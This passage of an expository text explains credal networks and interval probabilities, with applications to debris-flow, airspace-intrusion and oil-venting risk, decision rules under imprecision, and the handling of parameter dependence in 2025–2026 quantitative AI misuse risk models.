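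This result is compatible with the hardness of three-valued polytrees because solving the partition problem requires extreme precision. The two answers for the list 1, 2, 3 differed by about 0.009, but for a list that adds up to a million, the upper probabilities with and without an equal split can differ by less than one part in a trillion. Bounds accurate to 1% are too coarse to solve the partition problem, but they are usually good enough for a decision about risk. In the MAX-3-SAT construction, by contrast, one more satisfied clause changes the answer by 1/(m + 1), which is about 0.01 for a hundred clauses. The guarantee does not apply to that construction because its variables have as many values as there are clauses.

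In practice, people often use methods without a guarantee of speed or accuracy. *Multilinear programming* treats every uncertain local probability as an unknown and passes the formula for the outcome to an optimisation program. The formula may have exponentially many terms, so the analyst adds unknowns for intermediate sums, much as a Bayesian network algorithm stores partial results. If there is evidence, the analyst adds another unknown for 1/P(evidence) to avoid the division. The number of unknowns is still exponential in treewidth. Cozman and Mauá reported in 2020 that the method handles at most a few dozen variables, that few suitable solvers exist and that numerical problems are common.

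Another method, called a linear programming relaxation, gave the best results among the approximate algorithms. It fixes the probabilities of all variables except one, finds the best probabilities for that variable with a linear program, and then moves on to the next. The result never gets worse from one step to the next, but the search can stop before reaching the best one. Suppose two independent sources each answer yes with a probability between 0.3 and 0.6, and we want the highest probability that they agree. If both probabilities start at 0.6, the sources agree with probability 0.52. Lowering either one to 0.3 reduces this to 0.46, so the search stops, even though lowering both would raise it to 0.58. Restarting the search from several random points makes such failures less likely but can't rule them out.

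The search may report too low an upper probability of catastrophe, which is a dangerous error in risk analysis. Every value it finds belongs to a member of the strong extension, so the reported range can be too narrow but never too wide. For small graphs, the linear program for epistemic irrelevance gives an upper bound on the correct value. In this example the bound is about 0.657, so the upper probability under strong independence lies between 0.52 and 0.657, or between 0.58 and 0.657 if a restart happens to find the higher value. If the two limits are close, the analyst doesn't need an exact calculation.

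### Software

Cozman and Mauá list three software packages. CREMA computes exact bounds by tracking extreme points and approximate bounds by the linear programming method. OpenCossan, a Matlab tool for risk analysis, computes approximate bounds. The package iHMM computes exact bounds in hidden Markov models for the latest hidden state and the probability of the observations.

Ordinary Bayesian network software can also compute exact bounds using selectors. The user gives each selector equal probabilities of "yes" and "no" and asks for the most probable combination of selector values given that the outcome happened. Since all combinations were equally likely beforehand, this combination makes the outcome most likely and therefore identifies the interval ends for the upper bound. De Campos and Cozman recommend the program SamIam for such questions, though the user has to add the selectors.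 The conversion does not make the problem easier, because finding the most probable combination is itself NP^PP-complete in general.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Treewidth limits all these methods, and until October 2026 there was an argument that it always would. The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* was that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether all the clauses of a formula, each with at most three terms, can be true at once. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag (2010) used the hypothesis to argue that exact inference in Bayesian networks must take time exponential in treewidth. As Mauá and colleagues point out, any such limit also applies to credal networks, because they include Bayesian networks as a special case.

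On 26 October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated refutation of the exponential time hypothesis. Its algorithm counts the solutions of formulas with a fixed clause length in subexponential time and polynomial memory, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*. Anthropic announced its own refutation within hours and estimated that more than 800 papers had relied on the hypothesis, according to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. The computer-checked version of OpenAI's proof has a slightly weaker time bound than the paper, but Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that it still refutes the hypothesis.

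Kwisthout and colleagues argued that much faster inference would lead to a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT, which the hypothesis ruled out. Such an algorithm now exists, so their argument no longer holds. This does not provide a faster method for Bayesian or credal networks. The known exact algorithms still take time exponential in treewidth, but that limit no longer follows from a widely accepted conjecture.

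The entries in the complexity table do not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, because the proofs from the partition problem, MAX-3-SAT and E-MAJSAT do not use it. Subexponential time can still be far from polynomial. For example, a running time of 2^√n is subexponential, but it means 2¹⁰⁰ steps when n = 10,000. Nobody has ruled out a polynomial-time algorithm for the hard rows of the table, since whether P equals NP is still unknown, but finding one would prove that they are equal.

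## Credal networks built for real hazards: debris flows, airspace and operational risk

In the 1951 estimate on Yugoslavia, the phrase "serious possibility" stood for any probability from 0.2 to 0.8. Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that approved the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked a few days later what the phrase meant. Kent answered that the odds were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the chairman because his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members and found that each had different odds in mind.

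The interval used in *30 Years of Credal Networks* (Mauá and Cozman, 2021) reflects a disagreement among board members who each had a fairly definite number in mind. A single analyst who could not be more precise might have given the same interval, but would have needed more evidence to narrow it. The board members could have started by comparing their reasons.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, then drew up a table that gave each phrase a range:

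| Phrase | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Almost certain | 87–99% |
| Probable | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 2–12% |

They reserved "possible" for events nobody could put odds on, which comes close to a vacuous credal set. Their first version had eleven phrases, but they decided that intelligence evidence could not support such fine distinctions. Some colleagues, whom Kent called "poets", objected to any fixed meanings, and Kent gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary. Wark's survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on "probable" and much disagreement about other phrases. A modeller therefore can't safely read an interval off a written report and should ask the people who wrote it what they meant.

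### Debris flows in Ticino

A debris flow is a mixture of water, soil and rock that rushes down a steep channel. Antonucci (2008), in *Imprecise Probabilistic Graphical Models*, describes a credal network for this hazard in the Swiss canton of Ticino, built with the geomorphology expert Andrea Salvetti. The network has 23 variables. The last is the thickness of debris that a storm could set moving, classed as low, medium or high (more than 50 cm).

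The arrows in the debris-flow network follow the path of the water. Geology and permeability determine the soil type, and soil type and land use determine how much rain the ground can absorb. Rain in the previous five days reduces that amount. The remaining water runs off into the channel, where its depth depends on the area and shape of the basin and on the channel's width and slope. A physical theory then gives the thickness of debris that water of this depth could move. The final variable is the smaller of this thickness and the thickness of the debris in the channel.

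Six variables, including geology and land use, got their intervals from a national geographical database through the imprecise Dirichlet model. This method adds s imaginary observations whose results are unknown. If n of N real observations fall into a category, its probability lies between

n / (N + s) and (n + s) / (N + s).

With s = 2, an outcome seen in 8 of 20 observations gets an interval of 0.36 to 0.45, and one seen in 80 of 200 gets 0.396 to 0.406. With no observations, the interval is 0 to 1. Salvetti supplied intervals for four more variables, such as channel width and grain size. The other 13 are exact functions of their parents, so they needed no intervals.

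Antonucci assumed strong independence. So much of the network is exact that it is equivalent to only about 500 Bayesian networks, and Antonucci computed exact bounds by running a standard algorithm on each.

The first test used six places in Ticino where debris flows had occurred. To recreate what people could have known beforehand, Antonucci entered the rainfall expected once in ten years instead of the actual rainfall.

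| Site | Slope | Area upstream (km²) | Probability of high thickness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20.8° | 0.26 | 0.941 |
| 2 | 19.3° | 0.32 | 0.639–0.652 |
| 3 | 19.3° | 0.06 | 0.642 |
| 4 | 21.8° | 0.11 | 0.416 |
| 5 | 16.7° | 0.38 | 0.774 |
| 6 | 16.7° | 2.81 | 0.982 |

The results are almost single numbers because the observations and physical formulas leave little uncertainty. This does not prove the independence assumption was harmless. In the earlier chain of fault, test and log, strong independence also gave a single number, but epistemic irrelevance gave an interval.

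The grain size at site 6 was uncertain because the historical report excluded only two of the five possible sizes. Antonucci added a node for this incomplete observation and gave it a vacuous credal set over the other three sizes. The probability of high thickness then ranged from 0.949 to 0.988, so the danger was clear whatever the grain size.

A second test covered the basin of Acquarossa Creek, which had eight recorded debris flows in 150 years. Antonucci divided its channels into 6,310 cells, excluded 305 on physical grounds and computed bounds for the remaining 6,005. The resulting map marks every cell where the network cannot rule out medium or high thickness. The marked cells reach further upstream for a storm expected once in 100 years than for one expected once in ten.

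Salvetti found the results acceptable, but he had helped to build the network. All six test sites had debris flows, so a network that predicted high danger everywhere would have done even better. Measuring false alarms would require testing the network on channels where heavy rain caused no debris flow.

### An intruder in a no-fly zone

Switzerland closes the airspace around events such as the World Economic Forum in Davos. If a civil aircraft enters, the military has to judge why. Antonucci, Brühlmann and colleagues (2007), in *Credal networks for military identification problems*, built a network for this task with a group of Swiss Air Force experts. In the network, the intruder is either a renegade who wants to crash into the protected site, a provocateur making a demonstration, a pilot who has strayed in, or a damaged aircraft in an emergency. Nine other variables, including height,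 speed, type and response to radio calls, describe the aircraft and its behaviour.

The military learns most of these facts through sensors that can be wrong. For example, four kinds of sensor can report an aircraft's type. Each report depends on the true type and on the sensor's coverage of the area and its reliability. The network has arrows from the aircraft's height to the coverage and reliability of each kind of sensor, so height is an explicit common cause of their errors. Bad weather is another common cause, but the experts always know the weather and take it into account when they rate the sensors.

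Past intrusions were too few to provide useful frequencies. For the aircraft's behaviour, the experts and modellers agreed on principles (for example, a pilot who strays in by mistake usually flies a light aircraft) and then translated them into intervals. They assigned zero probability to combinations they considered impossible, such as a balloon that stays at high altitude.

The experts rated each sensor's reliability as high, medium or low and its coverage as full, partial or absent, so they did not have to state probabilities. They also listed which types of aircraft each sensor could confuse. A TV camera, for example, may mistake a light aircraft for a glider, but not for a helicopter. The modellers then needed only four intervals for each quality level, one each for a correct report, a report of a similar type, a report of a dissimilar type and no report. For a good sensor, these might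 be 0.9–1, 0–0.1, exactly 0 and 0–0.1. Six types of aircraft and seven possible reports would otherwise have required 42 intervals per level. *CREDO* (Antonucci, Huber and colleagues, 2013) presents a later military tool that lets experts express their knowledge in purely qualitative terms.

The network assumes strong independence and is too large for exact calculation. Antonucci and colleagues converted its variables into yes/no variables and ran loopy 2U, which gave approximate bounds in a few seconds.

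In a simulated test, a provocateur flew a helicopter very low near a protected site in the Alps without sending an identification code. The upper probability of a renegade was 0. The upper probability of a mistake was below the lower probabilities of both a provocateur and a damaged aircraft, but those two intervals overlapped. When the modellers assumed better height sensors, the overlap disappeared and the network correctly identified a provocateur.

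The experts reached similar conclusions about the test scenarios, but Antonucci admits that the modellers had designed the network to match the experts' judgements and that it needs deeper validation. The zero for a renegade is also suspect. All four intentions started with equal probability, so an exact zero can only come from zeros in the experts' tables or from the approximation. If it comes from the tables, no further evidence can raise it. A small positive number would be safer for the most dangerous possibility, unless the combination is physically impossible.

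### Venting an oil tank

Operational risk comes from people, procedures and equipment failing during ordinary work. In *Robust data-driven human reliability analysis using credal networks*, Morais, Estrada-Lugo and colleagues (2021) study an example from floating oil installations, where the crew has to release gas from the storage tanks to prevent excess pressure. In weak or unfavourable wind, the gas may reach a spark and catch fire, or set off detectors and shut down production.

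Morais and colleagues divided the operation into eight tasks and identified the likely human errors in each and the conditions that promote them, such as poor procedures or missing information. In the graph, arrows lead from these conditions to the errors and from the errors to the outcome. Most of the probabilities are frequencies in a database of 238 major industrial accidents. For example, 157 of the accidents involved a design failure, which gives a probability of 0.66.

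The database is too small to fill the larger tables. A wrong prediction about lightning depends on four conditions, each present or absent, and five of the 16 combinations never occurred in the 238 accidents. Some Bayesian network software fills such gaps with a probability of one half, but Morais and colleagues used the interval from 0 to 1. They chose the strong extension because its extreme points are ordinary Bayesian networks, and they computed approximate bounds by searching among those networks.

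| Error or outcome | Lower probability | Upper probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong prediction about lightning | 0.034 | 0.042 |
| Poor decision on whether to vent | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Error in operating the vent valve | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Emergency shutdown | 0.00006 | 0.13 |
| Fire | 0.00000008 | 0.0000006 |

The interval for lightning is narrow even though almost a third of its table is vacuous. If the probabilities of the four conditions are exact, the width of the interval equals the total probability of the five unseen combinations, which is less than 1%. The bounds for a shutdown, by contrast, differ by a factor of more than 2,000.

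This way of handling gaps is abrupt. A combination with no accidents in the database has a table entry of 0 to 1, but a single accident with that combination and without the error changes the entry to exactly 0. The imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 2 would give 0 to 0.67 after that accident and narrow the interval gradually as more accidents were recorded. Several entries in the lightning table are exactly 0, and some may depend on very few accidents.

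A more serious problem is that the database contains only accidents. Morais and colleagues conclude that operators misread the wind about 159 times per thousand readings, but errors are presumably far more common in operations that end in accidents than in routine work. None of the intervals allows for this difference. As a check, they note that most of their intervals contain the raw frequency of the same error in the database. Since the tables come from that database, this tests consistency more than accuracy.

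### Effort, size and the default assumption

The size of the tables limits all three networks. Each additional yes/no parent doubles the number of combinations that need an interval. In the venting network, most variables with more than four parents had combinations with no data. Experts cannot easily fill these gaps because, as Morais and colleagues point out, people struggle to judge the joint influence of more than three factors. The debris-flow network avoids much of this work by using physical formulas, and the airspace network does so by reusing a few standard intervals.

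A smaller graph needs less data and computing time. Morais and colleagues merged some tasks in a second version of their network, which cut the average computing time from 3.2 hours per variable to about 45 minutes and narrowed several intervals. The intervals narrowed because the new tables had fewer gaps, not because the merged network contained more information about venting. An analyst who merges variables to get narrower intervals should check that the merged errors have similar causes and effects.

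All three systems use strong independence, and Cozman and Mauá also emphasise it in a tutorial on the field's main results. The practical reason for using it is that analysts can reuse algorithms for Bayesian networks. None of the three systems' graphs is a tree, so the fast algorithm for epistemic irrelevance does not apply. The general linear program could need more than eight million unknowns for the debris-flow network, even if all 23 variables had only two values.

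Strong independence suits the debris-flow network fairly well, since many of its intervals describe unknown frequencies of soil and land types. It is harder to justify for the airspace network, whose intervals describe experts' opinions and are therefore open to de Cooman and colleagues' objection.

### Choosing when intervals overlap

When probabilities are intervals rather than single numbers, the option with the best expected value may depend on which distribution is correct. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several rules for choosing in this situation, and four of them give different answers in the following example.

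A village expects a storm. The probability p of a debris flow is between 0.2 and 0.8, and a flow would cause $100,000 of avoidable damage. The village has five options:

| Option | Expected cost ($1,000) | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 100p | 20–80 |
| Evacuate everyone | 50 | 50 |
| Evacuate one street, which avoids 30% of the damage | 20 + 70p | 34–76 |
| Put up a weak barrier, which avoids 5% | 10 + 95p | 29–86 |
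| Rehouse everyone for a year | 90 | 90 |

*Interval dominance* rejects an option if its lowest expected cost is higher than another option's highest. It rejects only rehousing, which costs 90, because a full evacuation never costs more than 50.

*Maximality* rejects an option if some other option is better under every distribution in the credal set. It also rejects the barrier, which always has a higher expected cost than doing nothing. Interval dominance does not reject the barrier because it compares the barrier's expected cost at one value of p with the expected cost of doing nothing at another.

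Levi's rule of *E-admissibility*, which keeps only options that are best under some distribution, also rejects evacuating one street. Doing nothing is better when p is below 2/3, and a full evacuation is better when p is above 3/7, so at least one of them is better at any given p. Maximality keeps the option because neither alternative is better at every p.

*Worst-case choice*, also called Γ-maximin, picks the option whose worst expected result is least bad. Here it recommends a full evacuation, whose worst expected cost is 50. It usually gives a single answer, but it can pick an option that is not best under any distribution. This happens in the earlier choice between $1 on heads, $1 on tails and a certain sum if the certain sum is 45 cents and the probability of heads is anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. The rule picks the 45 cents, although one of the two bets is worth at least 50 cents under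 every distribution.

The rules also differ in what they require from the network. Interval dominance needs only the two bounds for each option. Maximality needs bounds on the difference between each pair of options, and E-admissibility requires searching for a single distribution under which an option beats all the others.

Morais and colleagues say they use interval dominance to choose which cause of error to tackle first, but they actually choose the cause with the highest upper probability. For example, if one cause has a probability interval of 0.10–0.15 and another has 0.05–0.25, they choose the second, while interval dominance in the usual sense would leave the choice open. Their rule is cautious and tends to favour the least understood cause. To limit this effect, they recommend collecting more data or applying a penalty when an interval runs from 0 to 1.

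### Does a wide interval help anyone decide?

Intervals may leave a decision open just when someone has to act. An officer with an unidentified helicopter on the radar may get little help from the answer "provocateur or damaged aircraft". A small change in the estimates can also make a clear answer unclear. *Imprecise Probabilistic Graphical Models*, a set of lecture slides by Antonucci, de Campos and Corani (2010), uses a fault tree for a car's brakes. If two parts have each failed with a probability of at least 0.8, the brakes have failed with a probability between 0.64 and 1, so failure is more likely than not. If the lower bound for each part is 0.7, the interval becomes 0.49 to 1, which no longer shows whether failure is more likely than not.

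Antonucci and colleagues reply that a precise model hides the same ignorance. Suppose two sensors report whether an aircraft is hostile, which is initially as likely as not, and each sensor is right with a probability between 0.9 and 1. If both report a hostile aircraft, the probability that they are right is at least 0.988. If they disagree, the probability that the aircraft is hostile could be anywhere from 0 to 1. A precise model that makes each sensor right 90% of the time gives exactly 0.5 after a disagreement, the same as before either sensor reported. That result does not distinguish evenly balanced evidence from not knowing which sensor to trust.

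The reply is right about what the single number omits, but the interval from 0 to 1 overstates the ignorance, because it arises only because each sensor might be perfect. If each sensor is assumed to be right at most 99% of the time, the interval after a disagreement shrinks to about 0.08–0.92. The officer still has no clear answer, but a precise model would not give one either, since a probability of 0.5 favours neither conclusion.

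Precise models always rank the options, even when their numbers differ only slightly, which is an advantage for someone who must act immediately. A user of intervals can still choose by applying maximality or E-admissibility and then taking the remaining option with the best worst case. If there is time to gather more information, overlapping intervals can show where to look. In the helicopter test, the modellers found that better height sensors were enough to distinguish a provocateur from a damaged aircraft.

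## AI risk models of 2025 and 2026: stage estimates treated as independent

AI risk modellers are as short of data as the builders of the debris-flow and airspace networks, but most of them describe an unknown probability with a distribution instead of an interval. If an expert says that a step succeeds between 40% and 80% of the time, the modeller draws a curve over that range showing which values are more plausible, then combines the curves for all the steps. The result depends partly on whether the unknown probabilities tend to be high or low together, which is called parameter dependence here.

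### How current models combine stages

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, presents one of the most detailed methods. It multiplies how often someone starts a harmful sequence of events by the probability that the whole sequence succeeds and by the resulting harm. For deliberate misuse, it splits the frequency into the number of actors and the number of attempts each makes per year.

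Experts first help set these parameters for a world without AI. They then estimate what each parameter would be if an AI system could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty but usually failed at harder ones. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between those two values. After a group discussion, each expert may revise these answers. The experts answer the same questions for about five levels of difficulty, so the modellers can estimate the risk from a new AI system using its benchmark score.

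Murray and colleagues then fit a *Beta distribution*, a flexible curve over the range from 0 to 1, to each expert's answers about a probability. They combine the curves using *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which a computer draws a random value for each parameter, calculates the total risk, and repeats this many times to build a distribution of results. The draws are independent, so a high value for one step does not make a high value for the next any more likely. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps does not treat the events themselves as independent, because each probability is conditional on the success of the earlier steps.

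The method does keep some links between parameters. A higher benchmark score can raise several of them at once. Each run of the simulation also takes all its values from a single expert, which matters when some experts are more pessimistic than others. Suppose one expert gives each of five steps a probability of 0.5 and another gives each 0.7. If each run uses one expert's values, the probability that all five steps occur averages (0.5⁵ + 0.7⁵)/2, or about 10.0%. Averaging the two experts' estimates at each step before multiplying gives 0.6⁵, or about 7.8%.

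The simulation also draws each expert's values for different steps independently, although an expert who is unsure how useful AI is to attackers in general may err in the same direction on every step. Murray and colleagues also leave out the link between the probability of success and the number of actors, although they expect easier attacks to attract more people. Suppose there are equally likely to be 100 or 300 attempts a year, and each attempt's success probability is equally likely to be 1% or 3%. The expected number of successes is 4 if the two quantities are independent and 5 if the higher values always occur together.

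*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine human experts worked on one of them, which required 50 sets of estimates from each person. For the other eight, the researchers used one language model to simulate five experts. The estimated risk was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine cases, and lower in the other two. The researchers attribute the two decreases partly to simulated experts whose ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

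On the one attack that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Errors in the same direction multiply. If the number of actors, the attempts per actor and the damage are each estimated at half their true value, the estimated total is one eighth of the true total. Asking five personas of one model offers little protection against such errors, because the personas may share the model's mistakes.

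*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Bayesian network whose final node shows whether a risk has crossed a threshold. Its example, on phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving away information), links AI capabilities and defences such as email filters to the probability that an employee opens a malicious email. The network is an illustration, and the paper gives no estimate of the risk. The proposed method would combine the experts' opinions into a single distribution for each node, which loses the information about which experts are pessimistic at every node. In the example with two experts, this loss lowers the result from 10.0% to 7.8%.

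Wisakanto and colleagues use broad likelihood bands instead of curves. Murray and colleagues describe these as part of a ten-level matrix, with the probability of harm calculated as

P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse).

Bands are probability intervals, so their ends can be multiplied as in the six-premise argument. If the three factors lie in the bands 10–100%, 1–10% and 1–10%, their product lies between 0.001% and 1%. Each band covers a tenfold range, but the product's range is 1,000-fold. Reporting the result as a single tenfold band would require more information or an assumption about how the errors combine.

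### The workshop's criticism of independent parameters

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts. Jackson, Raman and colleagues write that most current models assume independent parameters and that this is "rarely justified". AI capabilities tend to rise together, so a system that is good at one stage of an attack is probably good at others. If experts underestimate its help at one stage, they have probably underestimated it at others too. Murray, a co-author, has built such models. Touzet and colleagues likewise say that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook dependencies.

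The workshop paper also cautions that modelling the links between parameters may require a separate correlation for each pair. Five parameters have ten pairs, and ten parameters have 45. Nobody has good data on these correlations, and the uncertainty about them could defeat the purpose of adding them. Jackson and colleagues therefore see a strong practical case for models with few parameters.

This is a good reason not to estimate 45 correlations, but a weak reason to set them all to zero. Zero is also an estimate, and it is too low if capabilities rise together. Modellers could represent the link with fewer estimates by replacing many of the separate correlations with a single node for the general usefulness of AI to attackers, with an arrow to every step.

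### Five steps calculated in three ways

Suppose a catastrophe requires five steps, and the probability of each, given that the earlier ones have happened, lies between 0.4 and 0.8. One modeller treats every value in that range as equally likely and draws the five values independently. Another draws one value and uses it for all five steps, as if a single unknown factor determined them all. An analyst who uses intervals assumes no curve and no link, and multiplies the ends:

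| Method | Mean | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent parameters | 7.8% | about 3–15% (central 90%) |
| One shared parameter | 10.8% | about 1.3–29% (central 90%) |
| Interval bounds | None | 1.0–32.8% (all values) |

With independent draws, high values for some steps usually offset low values for others, so the results cluster in the middle. A shared parameter removes this offsetting. It also raises the mean, because 0.8⁵ is much further above 0.6⁵ than 0.4⁵ is below it. The narrow range of 3–15% therefore comes largely from the independence assumption, since no expert gave an estimate more precise than "between 0.4 and 0.8".

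The interval from 1.0% to 32.8% holds however the five unknown probabilities depend on one another, because their product cannot be below 0.4⁵ or above 0.8⁵. It also holds for any probability distribution over the range from 0.4 to 0.8. This matters because treating all values in that range as equally likely is itself an assumption. If every step were known to have a probability near 0.5, the result would be about 3%, and near 0.7 it would be about 17%.

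### What the interval leaves out

The interval has no mean, so an insurer who needs the expected loss, or a government comparing the average benefit of two safety programmes, gets only a range. The interval also does not rank the values inside it, so 8% and 32% count equally, although 32% requires almost every step to be near its upper end. An analyst may therefore be unable to say which of two AI systems is more dangerous if one has an interval of 1–33% and the other 2–30%.

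The interval also doesn't account for the possibility that the network is missing an arrow between events. If the five estimates were unconditional, like those of the six specialists, the Boole–Fréchet bounds would run from 0 to 80%.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues ask for the probability of each step given only the previous step and the benchmark score. Leaving out the earlier steps is a smaller omission, but it can also cause an error. They argue that the previous step is enough because the attack fails if any step fails. This is true if nobody can attempt a step before completing all the earlier ones, since success at step two then implies success at step one. But they also say that the list of steps need not follow the order of events, and in that case the estimates can miss a dependence between non-adjacent steps.

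For example, suppose that steps one and three always succeed or fail together, with a 0.8 probability of success, and that step two succeeds independently with the same probability. Each step then has a probability of 0.8 given the one before it, and multiplying gives 51%. The correct probability that all three succeed is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. An analyst who multiplied three intervals of 0.4–0.8 would get an upper bound of 51%, which is too low even though every estimate is inside its interval. Widening the curves or linking the parameters would not fix the model, because it omits the dependence between the events themselves.

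Experts' intervals may also be too narrow to serve as strict bounds. In the SaferAI method, experts state how confident they are that the truth lies between their lowest and highest values. If that confidence is 80% for each of five steps, the probability that all five intervals contain the truth is about 33% if the errors are independent, and could be anywhere from 0 to 80% if nothing is known about how the errors are related. The product can still fall within its bounds when one interval misses the truth, but it may not. An analyst needs 98% confidence in each interval to be at least 90% sure that all five contain the truth, however the errors are related.

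### What regulators ask for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on its signatories to model systemic risks. According to the workshop paper, this is Measure 3.3 and applies to providers of the most advanced models. The Code calls for "state of the art" methods but does not define them, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what they are. The Code therefore gives developers no guidance on whether to report a single number, a distribution or an interval, or on how to treat dependence.

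Californian law requires developers of frontier models to assess catastrophic risks, such as events that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. This definition sets a level of harm but no probability, whereas aviation rules set both. Murray and colleagues point out that the US Federal Aviation Administration limits failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to less than one per billion flight hours.

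Touzet and colleagues outline a similar system for AI, in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. Jackson and colleagues stress that choosing the limit is a societal decision, not a statistical one. But regulators must also specify which result to compare with the limit. If the limit for the five-step catastrophe were 10%, the mean would be below it with independent parameters (7.8%) but above it with a shared parameter (10.8%).

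### A threshold below, inside or above the interval

A regulator could instead ask how likely it is that the true probability of the catastrophe exceeds the limit. The answers for the five steps are:

| Threshold | Independent parameters | One shared parameter | Interval of 1.0–32.8% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 100% | 100% | Risk is above the threshold |
| 5% | 78% | 63% | Undecided |
| 10% | 22% | 42% | Undecided |
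| 20% | 0.5% | 19% | Undecided |
| 40% | 0% | 0% | Risk is below the threshold |

When the threshold lies outside the interval, all three methods give the same answer, so there is no need to settle how the parameters depend on each other. For example, a threshold of 0.5% is below every possible value, and one of 40% is above them all.

Inside the interval, the probability of a breach can depend heavily on whether parameters are independent or shared. At a threshold of 20%, it is about 1 in 200 with independent parameters and almost 1 in 5 with a shared parameter. But at 5%, independence makes a breach more likely, because a shared parameter also raises the chance that every step has a low probability.

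If the result is undecided, the regulator must choose who bears the burden of proof. A cautious regulator would require the upper bound to be below the limit before allowing a system to be released, while a permissive one would intervene only if the lower bound were above it. The workshop paper suggests that setting or enforcing thresholds may require conservative assumptions and upper bounds, whereas rough or lower-bound estimates may be enough to decide which safety measures to try first.

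The interval also shows what evidence would change the result. Suppose the threshold is 10%. Even if research established that four of the five steps each had a probability of exactly 60%, the upper bound would still be 10.4%. But a safeguard that kept the probability of any one step below 24% would bring the upper bound under 10%, whatever the other four probabilities were within their intervals. One strong, well-tested safeguard could therefore help a developer meet the threshold more than better estimates of several steps would.

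A result below the threshold applies only to the scenario in the model. Murray and colleagues chose their scenarios from a much larger set. Their example lists of actors, targets and methods give 560 combinations. Because such models cover only some of the possible risks, several workshop participants regarded many current estimates as lower bounds on the total risk. An upper bound on the total also requires an interval for everything outside the model, as with the six premises.

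### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can object that the interval gives too much weight to its ends, but this objection depends on how the parameters are linked. The chance that all five steps have probabilities above 0.75 is 1 in 32,768 if the parameters are independent, which seems too unlikely a case to determine a decision, but 1 in 8 if the steps share one parameter.

The Bayesian can then assign a probability to the link too. A distribution over unknown probabilities is called a *second-order distribution*, and it need not make them independent. A *copula* can link them by joining their separate distributions into a joint one without changing any of them. A simple copula for the five steps gives them all the same value half the time and independent values the other half. The correlation between any two parameters is then 0.5, and the product of the five has a mean of 9.3% and about a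 10% probability of exceeding 20%. Another copula with the same correlation could give a different probability of extreme values. Murray and colleagues mention copulas but chose not to use them, for simplicity.

In *model averaging*, a related method, the analyst builds several models and takes a weighted average of their results. Giving equal weight to the independent and the shared model produces the same 9.3%. The workshop paper favours using several models and points to weather forecasting, where weighted averages give well-calibrated probabilities. Weather forecasters can learn the weights from thousands of past forecasts, but there is no record of AI catastrophes to learn them from. The paper acknowledges that nobody can test these models against outcomes. It also argues, more modestly, that models that give different estimates of a risk may still show the same safety measure reducing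 it most.

A supporter of imprecise probability would ask why the weight should be one half. If it can be anything from 0 to 1, the mean lies between 7.8% and 10.8%, and the probability of exceeding 20% lies between 0.5% and 19%. The resulting set of second-order distributions keeps more information than the plain interval. Here, the link between the parameters has a fairly small effect on the mean and a large effect on the extremes.

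The bounds on the mean hardly change if the analyst allows any dependence between the parameters, as long as each parameter is still equally likely to take any value between 0.4 and 0.8. The mean of the product is highest, at 10.8%, when all five parameters rise and fall together. The lower bound comes from the logarithm of the product, which is the sum of the parameters' logarithms. The average of a sum does not depend on how its terms are linked, and here it is about −2.65. The mean of a positive quantity is never less than the exponential of its average logarithm, so the mean of the product is at least e^−2.65, or 7.1%.

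An analyst who trusts the curves and needs only the mean can therefore report 7.1–10.8% without settling the question of dependence. If the analyst doesn't trust the curves, they can only report the wider interval of 1.0–32.8%, because all the steps might have probabilities near 0.4, or all near 0.8.

Data could eventually narrow the disagreement. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) describes how to build a credal set without a prior distribution. The set contains every model whose likelihood (the probability it gives to the observed data) is at least a fraction α of the highest likelihood. The set is large when there is little data and usually shrinks as evidence accumulates.

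The paper also notes that choosing by the worst expected result over a credal set guards against not knowing the right distribution, but can still allow a known risk of a terrible outcome if the average is favourable. It therefore uses a separate parameter for aversion to extreme outcomes. Distributions have the same problem if modellers use them only to estimate an average. Murray and colleagues say that their estimates cover uncertainty about average values, so the method probably understates the total when rare events cause most of the harm. They recommend modelling such events separately.

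### A credal network for AI catastrophe is still a proposal

As of December 2026, no published credal network appears to model an AI catastrophe. Some related work uses intervals without a network. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) suggest that an evaluator who is unsure how often an AI model gives false information might say "25% to 50%" instead of "40%". They studied fairness in hiring and found that almost none of the common measures there could express uncertainty as a probability.

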